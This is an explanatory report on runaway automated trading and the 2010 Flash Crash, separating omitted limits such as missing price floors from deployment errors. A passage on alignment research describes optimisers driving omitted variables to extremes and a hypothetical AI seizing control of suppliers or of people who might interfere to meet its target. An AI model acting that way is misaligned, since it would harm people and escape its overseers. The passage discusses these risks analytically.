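# Omitted constraints and deployment errors in runaway automated trading

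## How automated orders reach the market and how failures are investigated

Automated trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, currencies and other financial instruments with little or no human intervention in each order. Banks, brokers and investment funds rely on it for its speed and low cost, and because a program can watch all of the many venues that now compete for trade in the same share or currency at once. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) estimates that programs that carry out large orders handled $200 billion to $400 billion a day in the currency market in 2020. A study group of central bankers wrote the report for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks.

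In a runaway incident, an automated system keeps acting on a scale its operator did not intend, until something outside its own logic stops it or its order runs out. Well-known cases include the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share and futures prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, the flood of unwanted orders that the broker Knight Capital sent to US exchanges in August 2012, and Citigroup's mistaken sale of European shares in May 2022. In each case, one can ask whether people gave the system the wrong instructions or the wrong system was running. Firms need to check for both errors, because a line-by-line review of trading instructions will not reveal that one server still runs last year's code, and a firm that knows exactly what runs on every server may still order its software to sell at any price.

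### From a decision to a trade

Suppose a fund manager decides to sell 600,000 shares in a company while they trade at about $50, for a total of about $30 million. A trader enters the share, the quantity to sell and the method of execution in an order management system, the program a trading desk uses to record and track its orders. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) described one such system in the *Final Notice* (2024) fining Citigroup's London arm. Traders there who wanted to sell a basket of shares matching an index could set the size of the order by typing either the value of the basket or the number of index units. They then picked an execution strategy, and the system passed the basket on.

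The order next goes to an execution algorithm, a program that splits a large order (the parent order) into small ones (child orders) and times their release. In the BIS group's example, a parent order for $100 million becomes 100 child orders of $1 million each. A seller who shows the whole order at once will drive the price down before most of it has sold, because the order uses up the available buyers and other traders learn that a big seller has arrived.

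An order router then picks a trading venue for each child order. A simple router looks for the best price, while a more complex one also considers the size on offer, the length of the queue and how often the venue has filled earlier orders. Firms divide this work differently. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how Knight's router received parent orders and created the child orders itself. Wherever the splitting happens, some part of the system has to count the shares sold so far and stop when the parent order is full.

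At the exchange, the child order is matched against the order book, the list of all unfilled offers to buy and sell a given share, ranked by price. A market order trades immediately at the best price available, whatever that is. A limit order trades only at a stated price or better, so it may never trade, as the SEC explains in *Understanding Order Types*. Suppose the book holds bids, or offers to buy, for 20,000 shares at $50.00, 30,000 at $49.90 and 50,000 at $49.80, and the next bid is at $49.20. A market order to sell 100,000 shares fills every bid down to $49.80, at an average price of $49.87, and leaves the next seller with a best price of $49.20. A limit order to sell the same number at $49.90 sells 50,000 shares and leaves the other 50,000 waiting in the book.

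The depth of the book is the quantity on offer near the current price. Liquidity is a broader measure of how much one can trade, and how quickly, without moving the price much. Algorithms show only small child orders and renew them as they trade, so a market full of algorithms looks shallow at any instant even if it is liquid. The BIS group therefore put more weight on how fast new orders replace old ones.

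A large order to buy without a price limit can push up a share's price when market depth is low, as happened in a small accident at Citigroup in May 2018. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, describes the accident. Citigroup meant to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares for a client at the day's closing price, but both orders exceeded the exchange's size limit and were rejected. Staff then resubmitted an order to buy 2 million of the shares with no price limit, and nobody noticed that the sale had been rejected until the closing auction had ended. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price. The price fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

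### Pacing a large order

An execution algorithm needs a rule for how fast to sell, which can be based on time, trading volume or price. To sell the 600,000 shares, the trader could set the algorithm to sell 10,000 shares every minute, 10% of the previous minute's market volume, or as many shares as buyers will take at $49.50 or more. The table shows the sales in a single minute under each rule, assuming the order book is as described above whenever the price is $50.

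| Pacing rule | Quiet market (100,000 shares a minute, price $50) | Busy market (400,000 a minute, price $50) | Busy market after a fall (400,000 a minute, price $48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By time: 10,000 a minute | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| By volume: 10% of the last minute | 10,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| By price: all bids at $49.50 or more | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

In the quiet market, the clock rule and the volume rule both finish in an hour. When trading volume quadruples, the volume rule finishes in fifteen minutes, regardless of how the price has moved. The 10% in this rule is the participation rate, the share of recent market volume that the algorithm tries to trade. The price rule is the fastest while enough bids remain, but it stops once the price drops below $49.50.

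Real algorithms are less rigid than this. The BIS group describes a time-paced algorithm that may compare its progress with its schedule once a second, waiting if it is ahead and accepting worse prices if it is behind. The widely used VWAP (volume-weighted average price) algorithm bases its schedule on the volumes of past days, so it sells more at hours that are usually busy. In its basic form, it does not speed up in response to turmoil in today's market. Either algorithm can still push the price a long way if someone gives it too large an order and too little time, so some providers cap the pace that a user may request.

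Pacing sales by live volume has a weakness, because the algorithm's own sales are part of the volume it measures. The BIS group considered fifteen such algorithms operating at once, each aiming for 10% of the market. If all fifteen were selling, they would together try to sell one and a half times the volume traded a moment earlier. Their sales would increase the volume, which would lead them to sell still more, until the orders or the buyers ran out. Heavy trading is also poor evidence that willing buyers exist. Staff of the American regulators drew that lesson from the Flash Crash in a report that MarketWatch summarized in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

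Adding a price limit to any of these rules can keep the order from completing. The BIS group described a trilemma in which no algorithm can simultaneously minimize its effect on the price, minimize the seller's exposure to market swings, and guarantee that the order completes. A floor of $49.50 protects the fund from selling at $48 but may leave it holding half a million shares while the price falls to $40. Someone who sets no floor may therefore have forgotten it, or may have decided that finishing the sale mattered more.

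### Where a failure can enter

The instruction covers what to sell, how much, how fast and within what limits. If it contains a wrong number or lacks a limit, the programs downstream can do harm even when they all work perfectly. In the table, the volume rule sells 40,000 shares a minute at $48 because nobody set a minimum price.

Now suppose the trader did ask for a floor of $49.50, but technicians had left an old version of the program on one server, and that version does not apply price floors. The sales would look much the same from outside, but the fault would be in the installed code, and rereading the trader's instruction would not reveal it. Settings and data can go wrong in the same way, for example if the live participation rate is 100% when the firm approved 10%.

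The last place a fault can occur is in the limits outside the algorithm. A missing limit does not cause a failure by itself, but it lets an error made elsewhere grow. A limit's position also matters, because a check on orders entering a router cannot catch surplus orders that the router creates.

A pre-trade limit stops an order before it reaches the market. The Prudential Regulation Authority distinguishes hard blocks, which an individual trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader but let the trade proceed if the trader chooses. A kill switch halts a firm's own algorithm, and British rules, as summarised by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, require it to withdraw unexecuted orders immediately as well. An exchange trading pause stops everyone at once. Under a pilot scheme that the SEC and the exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash, trading in a share stopped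 across the US for five minutes if its price had moved 10% within the previous five. The BIS group found no such market-wide pause in spot currency trading, where each firm had to rely on its own safeguards and those of its counterparties.

For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), Britain's FCA looked at ten firms that trade on their own account. It reported separately on simulation tests, which show how an algorithm behaves in a stressed market, on deployment, which careful firms begin with small pilot trades, and on the checks that surround live orders. All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, but some lacked a formal written procedure for deployment, and some ran simulations that covered too narrow a range of market conditions. Ten firms are too few to give a rate for the industry, but the findings suggest that a firm can have adequate pre-trade controls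 and still be weak in testing or deployment.

### What the post-mortems can establish

Most of what outsiders know about runaway incidents comes from official documents written for different purposes. A staff report on a market event is meant to identify the causes. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) page that collects the official papers on the Flash Crash, describes this as the task of the two regulators' staffs. The staffs published preliminary findings in May 2010 and full findings that September. The findings were the staffs' own, and *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) notes that the commissions had expressed no view.

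A report of this sort can cover a whole market and need not blame anyone, so it tends to leave out who was responsible. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded from the full findings that there was "no one culprit". The staff did not name the fund whose large sale they described, and they declined to tell MarketWatch whether they were investigating it. The published summary describes how the fund had set its algorithm, but not who chose the setting or what they expected of it.

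The staff's account of the cause is also open to challenge. In a reply that the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reproduced, the exchange operator CME objected that the fund's contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and that the orders were legitimate. CME ran the market and had an interest in the answer, and a share of the whole day's volume is weak evidence of the fund's effect during the few minutes that mattered. Still, the staff's account was one interpretation of the data, and an informed party rejected part of it.

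A settled enforcement order has the narrower aim of showing that a firm broke a particular rule, and the firm accepts a penalty. The SEC stated that its order against Knight concerned the breach of a rule on risk controls, and Knight consented "without admitting or denying the findings". Citigroup went a little further by not disputing the FCA's findings (FCA, 2024), and it cut its fine from £39.7 million to £27.8 million by settling early. Neither firm contested the evidence at a hearing, and in both cases the regulator and the firm had reasons to agree on a text and close the case.

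Enforcement orders describe a firm's systems in far more detail than a market-wide report can, but they contain less information about what other firms did or why an employee made a mistake. A regulator enforcing a rule about controls will focus on missing controls, and so will describe almost any incident as a failure of limits, whatever caused it. Readers have to work out from the narrative whether the trouble began with the instruction or with the installed code, because the list of breaches does not show this.

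Official accounts of the same failure can disagree even about what happened. Two regulators fined Citigroup over the events of one morning in 2022, the FCA focusing on orderly markets and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) on the bank's risk management since 2018. Both recorded that a monitoring system had filtered out all but eight of a batch of alerts about the mistaken order. But the FCA called them information alerts, while the PRA called them suspension alerts, which would mean that the bank's software had already halted the orders concerned. The discrepancy hardly affects the fines, but it would affect any attempt to work out which warnings the staff on duty could have acted on.

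Incidents that don't disturb a market or break a rule lead to neither kind of document, so the public record over-represents large losses at regulated firms.

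## What an omitted constraint is

Suppose the fund manager with 600,000 shares to sell tells an execution algorithm to trade 9% of the market's volume and sets no minimum price. The price collapses, and the algorithm keeps selling down to $40. Nothing has malfunctioned, yet the manager would have ruled out a sale at $40 if asked beforehand.

Let f be the objective the system pursues, C the set of actions its instruction permits, and C* the smaller set of actions that its principals, the people on whose behalf it acts, would have endorsed. An omission has occurred when a faithful run of f, one in which the program does just what the instruction prescribes, stays within C but leaves C*. Here f is the sale of 600,000 shares at 9% of volume, C includes sales at any price, and C* includes only sales at, say, $49.50 or more. A sale at $48 is in C but not in C*.

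C is larger than C* for almost any instruction, since nobody lists everything they would object to. Most of these gaps do no harm because the program never does the unlisted things, so the definition refers to the run as well as the instruction.

One way to tell an omitted constraint from a deployment error is to ask whether the instruction would still have done the harm if it had been executed perfectly as written. For the manager who set no floor, it would have. If the manager did set a floor and an outdated program ignored it, perfect execution would have prevented the harm, so the fault lies in deployment. A "yes" does not prove that a constraint was omitted, however, because a mistyped quantity also does harm when a program executes it perfectly. In that case the error is a wrong value, and there may be no missing limit.

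### Why optimisers push omitted variables to extremes

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a general reason to expect harm from omissions. He wrote that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables in its environment "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and people may care a great deal about one of those variables. For example, suppose a program searches for the fastest way to sell the 600,000 shares. A lower price attracts buyers sooner, and price is not part of the objective, so the program keeps lowering the price until doing so no longer speeds up the sale, even if each cent given up saves only a little time.

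*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that even a modest target can lead an optimiser to extremes. A program told to make as many widgets as possible gains from dominating the industry. One told to make 15 can also gain from extreme measures, because its output varies by chance. If the designers score the program by −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, its expected score is −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)². Once ordinary methods have brought the average to 15, the program can improve its score only by reducing the variance, perhaps by taking control of its suppliers or of anyone who might interfere.

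Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned Russell's argument into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a robot receives a proxy objective that covers only J of them, with J smaller than L. The person's utility and the proxy are both continuous, and each increases with every attribute it includes. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and increasing any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources. The robot improves the proxy step by step until it is as high as resources allow.

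Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute in the proxy. That would raise its score, so the state would not be final.

That may be tolerable if the lowest value is not too bad. The main theorem gives the exact condition under which it is not tolerable. For any utility level u, the states that resources allow and that give the person at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If this holds for every u, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the person's utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it does not hold for some u,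 the guarantee fails for at least one proxy. When the condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. It is enough that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, that each unit of an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and that the benefit per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four are at 5. But the system keeps increasing revenue and engagement, and the total falls. If no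 attribute can go below zero, it ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, the other two at zero, and a total of 14.1.

### What carries over to a program that optimises nothing

The proof does not apply to a volume-following seller, because such a seller never compares outcomes and so never looks for a chance to accept a lower price in exchange for speed. The fund's loss on this sale also cannot be arbitrarily large, because the shares start out worth only $30 million. The example supports only the weaker claim that nothing protects a variable missing from the instruction, so the program will keep selling if something else drives the price down.

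An execution algorithm can do damage without being highly capable, because its owner has already connected it to the market and given it $30 million of shares to sell. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a highly capable optimiser with an imperfect objective brings about catastrophe while simple or random behaviour is safe. This seems to offer some reassurance about simple algorithms, but in the paper's example, an agent acting at random on the software of a power grid would struggle even to get a change accepted, a difficulty that an execution algorithm does not have.

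Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies are useful for simple programs too. One is to make the robot hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. A price floor is a crude version of this for a single attribute. Another is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees an improvement only if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Those conditions are hard to meet for a program that may send orders every second.

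### A seller that follows volume

Even if the program does not seek out extreme prices, the reactions of other traders may be enough to produce them. Zigrand, Shin and Beunza (2011) described how this can happen with an algorithm that sells more as volume rises, in *Feedback effects and changes in the diversity of trading strategies*, a review for the British government. Fast traders buy the algorithm's shares and, if no long-term investor steps in, pass them among themselves. Each pass adds to the volume, so the algorithm sells still more. The review attributed such loops to "a lack of common sense in the coding". CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that the algorithm of 6 May 2010 responded to rising volume in the same way.

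A small model shows how strong the reaction must be for the loop to run away. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let V(t) be all the trading in minute t, including the seller's own trades, and let x(t) be the seller's part:

x(t) = 0.09 V(t−1)

Other traders exchange B shares a minute for reasons of their own, and each share the seller sells prompts k further shares of trading by others. So

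V(t) = B + (1 + k) x(t) = B + 0.09(1 + k) V(t−1)

Each extra share of volume in one minute leads to 0.09(1 + k) extra shares in the next. If this feedback factor is below 1, each successive effect is smaller than the last, and volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09(1 + k)). If it is above 1, which happens when k exceeds about 10.1, volume keeps growing until the seller runs out of shares. In the table, B is 100,000 shares a minute, and volume equals B when the sale begins.

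| Extra trading per share sold (k) | Feedback factor | Volume settles at | Time to sell 600,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.10B | 61 minutes |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.82B | 38 minutes |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10B | 14 minutes |
| 12 | 1.17 | No limit | 9 minutes |

The instruction is the same in every row. When k is 9, the order runs out before volume reaches its settled level, but by then the market is trading nearly eight times as much as before the sale.

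The model must include a price to show what a floor changes. Suppose long-term investors will buy up to 20,000 shares a minute from the seller at $50, and every 1,000 shares sold beyond that lowers the price by a cent. When k is 4, the seller sells at most about 16,400 shares a minute, so the price stays at $50. When k is 9, sales pass 20,000 shares a minute in the third minute, and the last shares sell for about $46.66.

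A floor of $49.50 does not change the sale at k = 4. At k = 9, the floor halts the algorithm in the sixth minute, after it has sold about 156,000 shares. A minute without sales brings volume back to 100,000, so if the price recovers, the algorithm starts again at 9,000 shares a minute. The feedback factor is still 0.9, but the floor has interrupted the loop and left the fund with about 444,000 unsold shares. The instruction without a floor omits the same constraint at k = 4 and k = 9, but the run leaves C* only at k = 9.

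A rule that depends on price can also make a price fall worse. Unlike a floor, which stops sales at low prices, a stop-loss order triggers a sale once the price has fallen to a set level. Zigrand and colleagues describe a series of stop-loss orders in which each sale pushes the price down to the level that triggers the next.

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, used similar algebra to measure feedback in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of American shares. They estimated the branching ratio, which is the number of further price changes that each price change triggers directly. A cascade dies out if the ratio is below 1 and can explode if it is above 1. Their estimate rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to more than 0.7 from 2007. According to the review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015), Hardiman and Bouchaud instead found that the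 ratio had stayed close to 1 for a decade. The two teams disagree about the trend, but both found strong feedback by 2010. The branching ratio is not an estimate of k, because it counts price changes from every source, while k counts trades that a single seller prompts.

The weakest assumption in the model is that k stays constant however far the price falls. Kang Gao of Imperial College London and colleagues avoided it by simulating a market of many artificial traders, in work reprinted in *How Trading Algorithms Can Trigger Flash Crashes* (writedown, 2025). Crashes deepened as the seller's participation rate rose to about 5% but hardly changed above that, because at a low enough price long-term investors bought the rest of the order. In the simple model, cutting the rate from 9% to 5% at k = 9 would be a great improvement, lowering the feedback factor from 0.9 to 0.5, but in the simulation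 the same cut would achieve almost nothing. A firm that responded to a crash by reducing its participation rate might therefore be adding the wrong limit.

### Accepted risks, wrong objectives and surprises

A seller who must raise cash by tonight may prefer $40 a share to no sale. For that seller, C* includes sales at $40, and accepting a terrible price is a deliberate choice. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the objectives people give AI systems with contracts, which are also routinely incomplete. People leave terms out of contracts because complete ones are costly or impossible to write, because enforcement is expensive, and sometimes for strategic reasons.

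Distinguishing a deliberate omission from an oversight requires a record that someone considered the limit and rejected it. Such records are rarely public. Press reports named Waddell & Reed as the seller of 6 May 2010. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* quotes a statement from the firm that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. If the firm also believed this before the sale, it thought the danger was small, but that does not show that it considered a price floor and decided against one.

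When the objective itself is wrong, adding a limit does not give the principals what they wanted. If the manager meant to sell one company's shares and ordered the sale of another's, a price floor would make the sale more orderly, but the system would still be selling the wrong shares. The test is whether the principals would still have wanted the system to pursue f with the missing limit in place. The distinction between a missing limit and a wrong objective is partly a matter of notation, because a designer can express a concern about price either as a limit or, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, as a term in the objective. But a fund that regrets selling without a floor usually did want to sell, and in that case it is natural to treat the floor as a missing limit.

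A trader can set a limit without predicting the events it guards against. Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can usually patch an objective against a particular failure once they have identified it, but that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. It would be unfair to blame a trader for not predicting one exact chain of events. But a trader who has never heard of feedback loops can still set a price floor, and it will work just as well against a false rumour or another firm's typing error.

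Feedback was not new in 2010 either. Zigrand, Dave Cliff and Terrence Hendershott describe the crash of 1987 in *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2011). Programs meant to protect portfolios sold shares as the index fell. Those sales lowered the index further, which led the programs to sell more. According to the economist Hayne Leland, whom Zigrand and colleagues cite, the programs' users had intended to sell almost three times as much as they did.

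### The objection from hindsight

After any accident, someone can write down a limit that would have prevented it, such as a ban on trading between 2.30 and 3 p.m. that day. If C* is just any set of actions that excludes the accident, then every harmful run of a working system counts as an omission, and the term doesn't explain anything.

The objection fails because C* depends on what the principals would have endorsed when they gave the instruction, not on what investigators would choose after the event. There can be evidence of this, such as the principals' earlier orders, the firm's written policies, and the options on the screen in front of them. The principals must also have been willing to accept the limit's drawbacks, which for a price floor include holding shares in a falling market. The half-hour trading ban doesn't qualify, since nobody had a reason to want it that morning. Some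 sellers would have endorsed a price floor, but others would not, such as one who needed cash by that night.

The fund that made the sale on 6 May 2010 had earlier carried out one at least as large using algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume, according to the official summary that MarketWatch published. This makes it hard to argue that nobody could have thought of a price limit. However, the earlier sale does not show whether the fund overlooked the limit on 6 May or chose to do without it.

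## The 2010 Flash Crash sell algorithm

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund group set an execution algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts at 9% of the previous minute's volume, "without regard to price or time", according to the official summary that MarketWatch published. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC centred their final findings on this sale. The order had no price floor or minimum duration, which suggests an omitted constraint, but that diagnosis is uncertain because economists disagree about how much of the crash the sale caused, and because the fund may have been willing to sell at almost any price.

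### Twenty minutes of selling

One E-mini contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, so the order came to about $4.1 billion. The fund sold the futures to hedge shares it owned. If the index fell, the gain on the futures would offset some of the loss on the shares. When the sale began at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, the market was already short of buyers. Traders had been worried about Greek government debt since the morning, and the bids in the E-mini order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

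The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and rarely hold a position for long. Long-term investors also bought, as did arbitrageurs, who buy in one market and sell nearly the same thing in another when the prices diverge. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either the underlying shares or SPY, an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index, so the selling spread from futures to shares. The high-frequency traders soon held about 3,300 contracts together, near their usual maximum. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding, and the E-mini fell about 3%. As trading volume rose, the algorithm sold faster.

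For 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, trading more than 27,000 but ending up with only about 200 more than before. The price fell another 1.7%, to the day's low of 1,056. By 2:45:28, the algorithm still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, but there were bids for fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the depth at the start of the day.

At that moment the exchange, CME, paused E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that CME's software does this when a chain of stop-loss orders would otherwise move the price by more than six index points. Traders could enter or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place until an auction had set a new price. Buyers returned and the price began to climb. The algorithm finished at about 2:51, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level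 before the drop.

The table compares the algorithm's average pace before and after the pause with an earlier sale by the same fund.

| Sale | Contracts | Time taken | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier sale, first 75,000 contracts | 75,000 | More than 5 hours | Under 250 a minute |
| 6 May, up to the pause | About 35,000 | 13 minutes | About 2,700 a minute |
| 6 May, after the pause | About 40,000 | 5 to 6 minutes | About 7,000 a minute |

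The algorithm sold fastest while the price was recovering. Its target followed the previous minute's volume, so much of the burst of trading just before 2:45:28 could raise its selling rate only after the pause. Feedback between the algorithm's sales and market volume may well have deepened the fall in the preceding minutes, but the heaviest trading came too late to add much to that effect. Once buyers had returned, the market could absorb 7,000 contracts a minute while prices rose.

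A second collapse, in individual shares, began at about 2:45. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and the fall in the index triggered many of these pauses at once. Staff then had to work out whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether they had missed news of some catastrophe. Some firms offered to trade fewer shares, and a significant number withdrew. In some shares the only remaining bids were stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that market makers post far from the market price to meet their duty to quote.

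Orders without a price limit traded at those placeholders. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many came from small investors. Limit orders would have protected these sellers, so the day's most extreme prices were partly due to missing price limits on many small orders as well as on one very large one.

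### What the fund's earlier sale shows

In the twelve months before the crash, only two traders had sold as many E-minis in a day, and one of them was this fund. In that earlier sale, the fund entered some orders by hand over the day and placed others through algorithms that took account of price and time. It took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, whereas the algorithm used on 6 May sold the same number about fifteen times as fast.

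The comparison suggests that a sale's size alone does not cause a crash. It cannot show that a price limit would have prevented this one, because the two sales differed in too many ways. The earlier sale involved human traders, a slower pace, and rules about price and time. On 6 May, the market had already lost more than half of its E-mini bids before the fund began selling. One sale of each kind is too few to separate the effect of the selling method from the effect of the market.

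The fund also could not have repeated the slow method that afternoon before the stock market closed at 4 p.m. Selling evenly over the remaining 88 minutes would have required about 850 contracts a minute, more than three times the earlier pace but less than a quarter of the fund's average pace on 6 May.

### Whether the order was big enough to matter

In the statement FOW quoted, Waddell & Reed, the reported seller, argued that its trades were only 1% of the day's volume, or 75,000 contracts out of 5.7 million. CME defended the order in similar terms. Waddell & Reed added that the E-mini had rallied during its trade, and that the gap between the best bid and the best offer had widened for less than a second. The rally is poor evidence that the order was harmless, because it came after the pause, and the price was mostly falling while the algorithm sold its first 35,000 contracts.

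The staff's net trading figures give a better sense of scale because they leave out contracts that changed hands many times within minutes. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while long-term buyers bought about 50,000. The algorithm sold 35,000, which was over 40% of the net selling and more than the whole shortfall of about 30,000. Without those sales, there would have been slightly more buying than selling if all other trades had stayed the same. Other trades would have changed, however, because some traders bought and others sold in response to the price drop. The fund was a significant seller, but other investors accounted for more than half of the net selling.

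A small share of daily volume can also mislead investors who judge an index order by their experience with single stocks. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, measure time by the pace of market events instead of the clock. By their estimate, events in the stock market as a whole pass about 225 times as fast as in the market for a less actively traded single stock. Selling 5% of one day's volume in index futures is then like selling 5% of such a stock's volume every day for 225 days, so these investors will badly underestimate the order's effect.

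Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicts that an order of the fund's size would lower the price by only 0.61%. The conventional method, which assumes that selling 1% of a market's value lowers prices by 1%, predicts 0.03%. The price actually fell 5.12%. Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that unusually rapid selling magnified the fall. In October 1987, the price fell 22% amid large opening sales that the press attributed to the investor George Soros, then also recovered within minutes. The formula predicts a fall of 6.27% for those sales. When the bank Société Générale quietly sold a rogue trader's much larger positions in January 2008, the market fell 9.44%, a little less than the formula predicts.

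These cases fit the idea that speed matters, but they do not establish it. The formula includes neither the speed of a sale nor the state of the market, so either could explain the gap in 2010. The difference matters for deciding what limit the order lacked, because a slower sale would have helped if speed was the cause, but a market that was already fragile might have crashed anyway.

### Why so few buyers remained

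Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every completed E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the account behind each one, and sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their behaviour. They classed accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little as intermediaries, calling the 16 busiest high-frequency traders and the rest market makers. Over the four days, the two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund's order. Their capacity to absorb a sale was small on ordinary days too, but nobody would notice until a seller needed more.

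To see whether the intermediaries behaved differently in the crash, the team estimated how each group's holdings changed from one second to the next:

Δy(t) = α + φΔy(t−1) + δy(t−1) + Σ β(i)Δp(t−i) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the group's total holding in second t, Δp is the change in price, and the sum covers the current second and the previous twenty. The coefficients β(i) describe how the group tends to buy or sell as the price moves, and ε(t) is the part the equation leaves unexplained. The team then let the coefficients take different values during the fall. For the high-frequency traders, only one price coefficient changed significantly and a joint test found no significant change overall, but the market makers' pattern did change.

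This is evidence against the idea that high-frequency traders panicked, though their usual behaviour could still do harm. In the three days before the crash, they made about 34% of the sales that hit existing bids, but 55% of those just before the best bid fell. A trader who does the same in a collapsing market pushes prices down further without changing strategy.

The study covers only completed trades, so it does not show bids that traders cancelled before anyone could sell to them, and those cancellations helped empty the order book. The staff had also relied on an early version of the study for their account of the E-mini, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

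In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) put more weight on the links between markets. A large seller of E-minis normally also reaches buyers of SPY and individual shares, because arbitrageurs buy the futures and sell the equivalent elsewhere. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller can sell only to buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence that this happened in the crash, and they find that such a breakdown can be very costly for the seller.

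*Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) reports that the small gaps between prices that should match across trading venues became abnormally wide seconds before the fall, both for the E-mini and SPY and for the 31 shares that crashed hardest. Shares in which arbitrage broke down earliest were the first to crash, according to an article on the research in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. The theory predicts this order, but approaching trouble could have both driven off the arbitrageurs and lowered the price.

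The theory is harder to reconcile with interviews in which arbitrage firms told the staff that they were still buying E-minis and selling SPY or shares as the market fell. Kirilenko and colleagues likewise found that a group of traders that probably included many arbitrageurs absorbed most of the imbalance between long-term sellers and buyers. Arbitrage seems to have transferred much of the sale to other markets at first and weakened near the end. If so, the algorithm lost its access to outside buyers while it was still set to follow volume.

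The market data firm Nanex disputed that the algorithm pushed the price down at all. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Nanex concluded that the algorithm only posted offers and waited for buyers to accept them, and that most of its sales came after the low. The timing is consistent with the staff's own figures, which show that about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts were sold after the pause. But the claim that the algorithm only posted offers conflicts with evidence from Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from Waddell & Reed itself. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the pair found half of the sell orders were market orders. The other half were limit orders, which may also have traded immediately, since an offer to sell at or below the best bid does so.

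### The spoofing case

In 2015 the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel before anyone can trade with them. He allegedly placed large sell orders for E-mini futures somewhat above the market price so that other traders would expect the price to fall. The authorities alleged that this also contributed materially to the Flash Crash, and their experts presented analyses in which such imbalances between buy and sell orders affected later prices. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, so the claim about the crash was never tested at trial.

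Aldrich and colleagues tested whether Sarao's orders caused the crash, using a millisecond-accurate record of the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini order book. They confirmed that offers far from the current price had piled up in the hour before the crash, as one would expect if Sarao was spoofing. But on the days they sampled, imbalances that deep in the book had almost no relation to the price movements that followed. They concluded that his orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that the data were consistent with the staff's explanation of a large, badly executed sale in a stressed market.

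They could not rule out that some firms' programs monitored the deep part of the order book and withdrew because of what they detected there, since outsiders have no access to those programs. Even if Sarao did drive buyers away, his orders would be one more reason the market was weak that afternoon, and the fund's algorithm would still have been selling without a minimum price.

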